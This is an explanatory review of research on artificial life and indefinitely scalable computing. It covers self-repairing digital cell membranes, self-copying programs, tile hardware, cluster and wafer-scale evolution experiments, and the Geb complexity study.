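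The membrane atoms store no information of their own and respond only to the arrangement of atoms around them. Biologists call this form of coordination stigmergy and study it in insects such as termites, which respond to what other termites have already built. Storing no information should make the membrane easier to repair, because a new membrane atom needs no data from the one it replaces and there is no stored data for a fault to corrupt. Small's road signs, by contrast, depend on stored numbers that can be wrong.

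Ackley wrote C211 in SPLAT (Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text), an extension of the ulam language. SPLAT lets a programmer type a rule as two small pictures, one showing a pattern to look for and the other showing what should replace it. In this style, the Fork Bomb would look roughly like this, where the question mark stands for any content:

```
F ?   becomes   F F
```

The notation suits membranes well, where an atom's position matters more than anything it stores. Ackley needed very little code to let one cell split into two or two cells fuse into one.

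C211 moves and changes size and shape, but it does no useful computation yet. It is more like a container for programs that nobody has written yet. Ackley left dozens of bits free in each cytoplasm atom for them, and he expects future behaviour to come from engineering, evolution or both. He hopes that a series of such membranes will eventually make "digital multicellular organisms" possible. He and Elena Ackley have also developed methods for tracking the life histories of individual cells.

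In 2019 Ackley presented C214, a cell with better self-repair and several layers of active defence. He placed it in an environment that was "deliberately destructive", though not literally malicious, and therefore harsher than hardware that fails now and then. The median survival time of C214's membrane was more than ten times that of C211's.

This is a large improvement, but Ackley developed C214 to survive in a hostile environment, so it may do less well against kinds of damage he did not plan for. The comparison also combines the effects of repair and defence, so it does not show how much each contributed. And a ratio cannot show whether the membrane lasts as long as a program inside it would need. C214 also has a new cytoplasm, arranged as a grid, which Ackley intended as a more stable environment for such programs.

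### Programs that copy themselves

A cell reproduces by splitting only if both halves get everything they need to split again. In *Self-Replicating Distributed Virtual Machines*, Williams worked on this problem without a membrane. The paper appeared in the same 2014 conference proceedings as Ackley and Small's.

Williams's earlier programs relied on extra copies of each wandering instruction. The new programs produce these copies themselves. The smallest has 37 numbered parts, which it finds and copies in numerical order. When it copies the last one, execution starts again in both the original and the copy.

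Copying speeds up as it goes on, because instructions meet more often when there are more of them. Williams averaged ten runs on a grid of 256 × 256 sites and fitted this curve, where t is the time in millions of updates:

number of copies = (t / 97)^5 + 1

The number of copies reaches two at t = 97. The next three doublings, to 4, 8 and 16 copies, each take only 22 to 24 million updates.

Williams then found a faster arrangement, in which short bonds link the parts into a loop in numerical order. To send a message, a part takes the recipient's number. The loop constantly sorts itself, so the sender soon moves next to the recipient, delivers the message and takes back its own number. With this method, the fitted curve for the 37-part program reaches two copies after 0.45 million updates, about 200 times sooner than with the earlier arrangement.

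The loop also gives each program a kind of life cycle. New parts leave the mother loop and assemble into daughter loops, one part at a time. When the mother program finishes, its loop falls apart, and its parts can join the daughters.

The 37-part program copies itself by reading its own parts directly. Williams also built three larger programs, with 107, 327 and 990 parts, that each contain a description of themselves. Each program uses its description as instructions for building a new program, then copies the description into it. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. In the largest program, the description is source code in a high-level language, and the program includes a compiler that turns the code into working parts. Williams verified that this program copies itself perfectly from one generation to the next.

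It does so very slowly. One execution of the smallest program takes 27,000 AEPS, and one of the largest takes 25 million. At 100 events per site per second, these would take four and a half minutes and almost three days, not counting the time the daughter loops need to assemble. So far the programs compute only their own copies, and Williams acknowledges that they must become more efficient before they can be useful.

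The larger programs would also be hard to fit on a real MFM. Each part in a loop stores four addresses: its own, a backup of its own, and the highest and lowest in the loop. The 990-part program uses up to 18,000 objects at once, so each address needs 15 bits and the four together need 60. An atom in the 2012 version of the MFM had only 48 bits free. Any fixed atom size therefore limits the size of a program but not the number of copies, since all copies use the same addresses.

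These programs reproduce but do not evolve. Williams notes that they have no source of variation yet and no way to keep each program's parts separate from the others'. Tierra and Avida, two earlier alife systems, by contrast, randomly change their programs, so the offspring vary. In Williams's system, a daughter loop accepts any free part with the right number, whichever program made it. If one program acquired a useful change, the changed part could end up in another program's daughter, and selection would have no distinct line of descent to act on.

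Williams notes that membranes solved this problem for living things by isolating their genomes. C211 and C214 have a membrane but no self-copying program inside it, so the two lines of work complement each other. By the end of 2023, Ackley had built a digital cell that copies itself.

Whether a population of such cells can last depends on how fast they copy themselves and how fast damage destroys them. Suppose a cell needs a time T to make one copy, and let s be the share of cells that survive that long. Each survivor then leaves two cells, itself and its copy, while the others leave none, so

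average number of cells for each original cell = 2s

The population grows only if s is more than one half, so copying has to take less time than the median survival time. This estimate assumes that there is free space, every copy is perfect and both cells start the next round undamaged. A result like C214's matters for reproduction because a cell that typically survives ten times as long has ten times as long to finish a copy. Any useful computation the cell does before it reproduces has to fit into the same period.

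## Attempts to scale on physical tiles and conventional computers

The programs described so far ran on tiles simulated by an ordinary computer. Simulation is enough to test whether a switch can rebuild itself, but the claim about scaling concerns separate machines joined by real connectors, which bring delays and faults that nobody programmed.

### From the first tiles to the T2 project

Ackley's work on physical tiles goes back to about 2009. A machine of unlimited size has no total speed, so in his 2011 slides Ackley compared tile designs by quantities that do not depend on the number of tiles. These included the event rate per site and computing density, which is the number of instructions a tile can perform per second per unit of mass. He estimated 4.4 million instructions per second per gram for the IXM-1 board and 26 million for the XMOS XK1 board. These are peak figures for the hardware,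 and the slides include no measured event rate.

In 2016 the work was still "mostly in simulation". Ackley hoped that compiled ulam programs would soon run on live tiles, and noted that the design needs only conventional electronics manufacturing.

By 2019 Ackley was building new hardware in the T2 Tile Project. Hurst (2021), in *Why we might transform computers into “tiles”*, describes the tiles as small, flat boxes with connectors on all four sides. People can plug tiles in or remove them while the rest keep working. Ackley had built several working prototypes, and a picture in the article shows seven tiles running together.

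Seven tiles are enough to try out the connectors and locks, but they provide little evidence of scaling. A tile negotiates locks only with its immediate neighbours, so its event rate should drop as it gains neighbours and level off once it is surrounded. Testing this would mean comparing surrounded tiles in arrays of different sizes, but an array of seven can have at most one. Natural faults would also be rare. If each tile failed once in ten years, seven tiles would have a failure about every 17 months, so an experimenter would have to cause damage deliberately.

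The project's status in 2026 is unclear. In April 2024 *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* called it ongoing. Ackley, an emeritus professor since 2018, lists his work on a computer of unlimited size as "2009–present" on his university page. None of these accounts gives an event rate for the T2 tiles or records what failed.

A hardware designer's blog post, *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019), raises a different objection, that the atoms run inside a virtual machine, which runs on the conventional architecture Ackley wants to leave behind. This is factually right, since each tile in Ackley's design is a small conventional computer, although Hurst writes that the tiles have no CPU. Indefinite scalability permits that, however, because the machine grows by adding tiles of a fixed size.

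The post describes the drawbacks of giving every site its own processor. Sites would have to query one another through hardware, and each would need its own copy of the program. When many sites share a processor, an atom's code can read neighbouring sites because they all lie in the same memory, and all atoms can use one library of code. But if that processor fails, all of its sites are lost (2,304 with the 2012 tile size).

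### Practical scalability and long-range links

Matthew Andres Moreno and Charles Ofria would rather start with the computing clusters that laboratories already have. In *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability*, they call their immediate aim "practical scalability", meaning effective use of hardware already on sale. They expect artificial life to grow in steps similar to those of deep learning. The designers of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, adapted it to run on several graphics processors, and its success eventually led companies to build specialised chips.

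Ackley and Small concede that today's clusters lack fault tolerance and cannot be extended arbitrarily. But clusters can have hierarchical links, which connect distant processors in few steps. In a square grid of a million processors, a message between two random processors needs about 667 steps on average if it can pass only between neighbours. If the processors are instead the leaves of a binary tree, no message needs more than 40.

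Ackley's rules, as given in the 2011 slides, exclude every network whose diameter grows only with the logarithm of its size. This includes "small-world" networks, where a few long links keep all points close together. The top links of a tree get longer as the machine grows, and because no signal travels faster than light, their delay cannot stay fixed.

Moreno and Ofria accept the physics but argue that, at a single site, the number of steps is likely to matter more than the speed of light. If the million processors fill a hall 100 metres wide and each step takes a tenth of a microsecond, the 667 local steps take 67 microseconds and the 40 tree steps take 4, while light crosses the hall in a third of a microsecond. Light would take about as long as the tree steps only in a machine about a kilometre wide.

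Ackley's best reply comes from Moreno and Ofria's own mathematics. They examined a hierarchical program on a grid that has only local links, and found that its average connection need not lengthen as the grid grows. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each node of a tree has four children, and lay the tree out over a square grid of n processors. The lowest level has n connections, each about one step long. Each higher level has a quarter as many, twice as long:

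total length = n + 2(n/4) + 4(n/16) + … ≈ 2n steps

There are about 4n/3 connections, so their average length is about 1.5 steps at any size. A program like this loses little without long-range hardware, as long as most of its traffic stays at the lower levels.

That reply fails when the long connections carry much of the traffic, or when the network connects many processors to random partners. In the second case, the average connection length grows as a power of the machine's size on a local grid, but would grow only logarithmically with hierarchical links.

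Which kind of network would evolve is an open question. Moreno and Ofria extended DISHTINY, a model of evolving multicellular organisms, so that cells could grow connections to distant cells. In one evolved strain, cells at the edge of an organism seemed to use these connections to request resources. When the researchers returned the messages to their senders, the altered strain died out in all 16 competitions with the original. The connections were useful to the organism, but the prototype ran on two threads of one multiprocessor, so it could not test the benefit of long-range hardware.

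The dispute seems fairly narrow, since programs could use fast long links wherever they exist, as long as they still work when those links are slow or missing. Evolved programs might not keep working in those cases, because selection doesn't favor keeping an ability that programs never need on the current machine.

### Best effort on a cluster

The 2026 study by Moreno and colleagues tested DISHTINY on a real cluster. They stopped making processes wait for one another after each update and let a process discard a message if its outgoing buffer was full. The network still delivered every message that a process sent.

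They ran 1, 4, 16 and 64 processes, each on a separate machine with 3,600 simulated cells, so the world grew along with the hardware. They also tested graph colouring, which requires much more communication. The goal in that task is to give each point of a grid a different colour from its neighbours. The table shows the speed of each process when 64 were running, relative to the speed of a single process running alone.

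| Task | Synchronous | Best effort | Gain in speed at 64 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISHTINY | 47% | 92% | 2.1 times |
| Graph colouring | 5% | 64% | 12.5 times |

The gain is relative to 64 synchronous processes, not to one process. DISHTINY benefits, probably because its evolved programs take different times to run and a synchronous system makes every process wait for the slowest. In graph colouring, the best-effort version also left 73% fewer errors than the synchronous one. For DISHTINY, the researchers report speed but not whether the relaxed rules changed what evolved.

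They compared the quality of service with 64 and 256 processes on graph colouring, measuring the time per update, message delays, the share of messages lost, and how unevenly messages arrived. With 256 processes, the median process did no worse on any of these measures, but the worst cases were worse on all of them. The most extreme cases came from one faulty machine. In a separate comparison with and without that machine, including it made some of the worst values orders of magnitude more extreme, while the medians stayed stable.

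This is the best evidence here for one part of Ackley's argument, that a local fault can stay local if nothing has to wait for the faulty part. But it covers only a fourfold increase, and a stable median is not always enough, because in an evolving population an odd region of the machine could produce a lineage that spreads everywhere.

### Nearly a million processors on one chip

Moreno and colleagues' other experiments used the Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip that Cerebras makes for AI work. Its third generation has 883,350 processors in a grid of 755 by 1,170. Each has 48 kilobytes of memory, runs independently and communicates directly only with its neighbours, so the chip looks much like a Movable Feast Machine.

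In one run, 226 million very simple agents evolved for 5 million generations in about ten minutes, which amounts to over 10^15 replications. For comparison, *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* gives about 200 million replications a day for Avida on one processor, though Avida's organisms are whole programs. A complete family tree would have been impractically large, so each agent carried a 64-bit inherited marker, and the researchers estimated ancestry from a sample of these markers.

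The sampling also tolerated a real hardware fault. In late February 2026, part of one row on the chip began to corrupt data leaving the chip, which damaged 0.03% of the collected genomes. The work continued for the two months that the chip remained in service. Checks confirmed that the fault did not affect the simulation itself, so the episode does not show whether the evolving population could survive faulty processors.

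Lineages tended to drift from the bottom of the chip to the top because agents migrated slightly more often in that direction. The researchers discovered this bias only when they mapped the agents' ancestry, and they then corrected it.

The chip shows that asynchronous, local computing can work with close to a million processors, far more than any tile array described above. But its design limits how far it can scale, because data can leave only at the edge. Doubling the chip's width and height would quadruple its processors but only double its edge, halving each processor's share of the output.

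### Geb and a second meaning of scalability

More hardware helps evolution research only if larger worlds evolve something that smaller ones do not. Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tested whether they do. Geb is a two-dimensional world of agents whose genes build their neural networks. The researcher sets no fitness score. Agents survive or die through their interactions, and they have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another.

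Two settings limit complexity in Geb. A square world of length L holds at most L² agents, and each agent may have at most M neurons. Channon tried lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 with neuron limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160, and ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times, with some runs taking years. He defined an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in developing its neural network. For each combination, he averaged the complexity of the most complex agent over the 20 runs, between time steps 2 million and 3 million.

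When he raised only one limit, maximum complexity levelled off. When he raised both together, it kept rising over the whole range he tested, but only logarithmically. His fitted model for raising both simplifies to

maximum complexity = a + b × log(LM / (L + M))

where a and b are constants. Start with L and M both at 20, so that the fraction is 10. Doubling both makes it 20. Raising M alone, however far, can never quite bring it to 20, so an unlimited supply of neurons is worth less than one doubling of both limits.

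Because growth is logarithmic, each doubling of both limits adds the same amount, b × log 2, while allowing four times as many agents. Ten such additions would require a world with room for about a million times as many agents. Channon concludes that evolving anything comparable to natural complexity in a feasible time will almost certainly need faster growth, perhaps through major transitions like the one from single cells to multicellular bodies.

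He also considers whether the rise is an artefact of sample size, since larger samples tend to have higher maximums. He rejects this because enlarging the world alone did not raise complexity indefinitely, but that may not rule it out completely. If the neuron limit caps how complex any agent can be, a rise caused by sampling would also level off at the cap and resume when the cap was raised. Comparing equal-sized samples of agents from each world would help to separate the two explanations.

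Channon takes his definition of indefinite scalability from the 2014 paper but applies it to evolving systems. Ackley and Small meant that engineers can enlarge a computer without redesigning it. An engineer can partly check this by looking for limits in the design, such as fixed-width addresses. Channon means that when an evolving system reaches a ceiling, raising its physical limits produces a higher ceiling, and so on without a known end. This depends on what evolves, so only experiments can reveal it, and Channon claims it only "to the extent evaluated so far".

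A computer's ability to keep growing does not imply that what runs on it will become more complex, or the reverse. A Movable Feast Machine full of Fork Bombs could grow forever without producing anything more complex than a Fork Bomb. Geb's complexity rose when Channon changed two software settings, but this did not test whether any computer can keep growing or survive its own faults.

Geb therefore cannot support the claim that building unlimited computers requires artificial life. It bears on the other half of the 2014 thesis, about why artificial life researchers should care about scale, and Moreno and Ofria cite it as evidence that a shortage of computing power holds the field back. Its support for that half is mixed, because larger worlds evolved more complex agents, but the gains were so small that a better-designed world might help more than a bigger machine.
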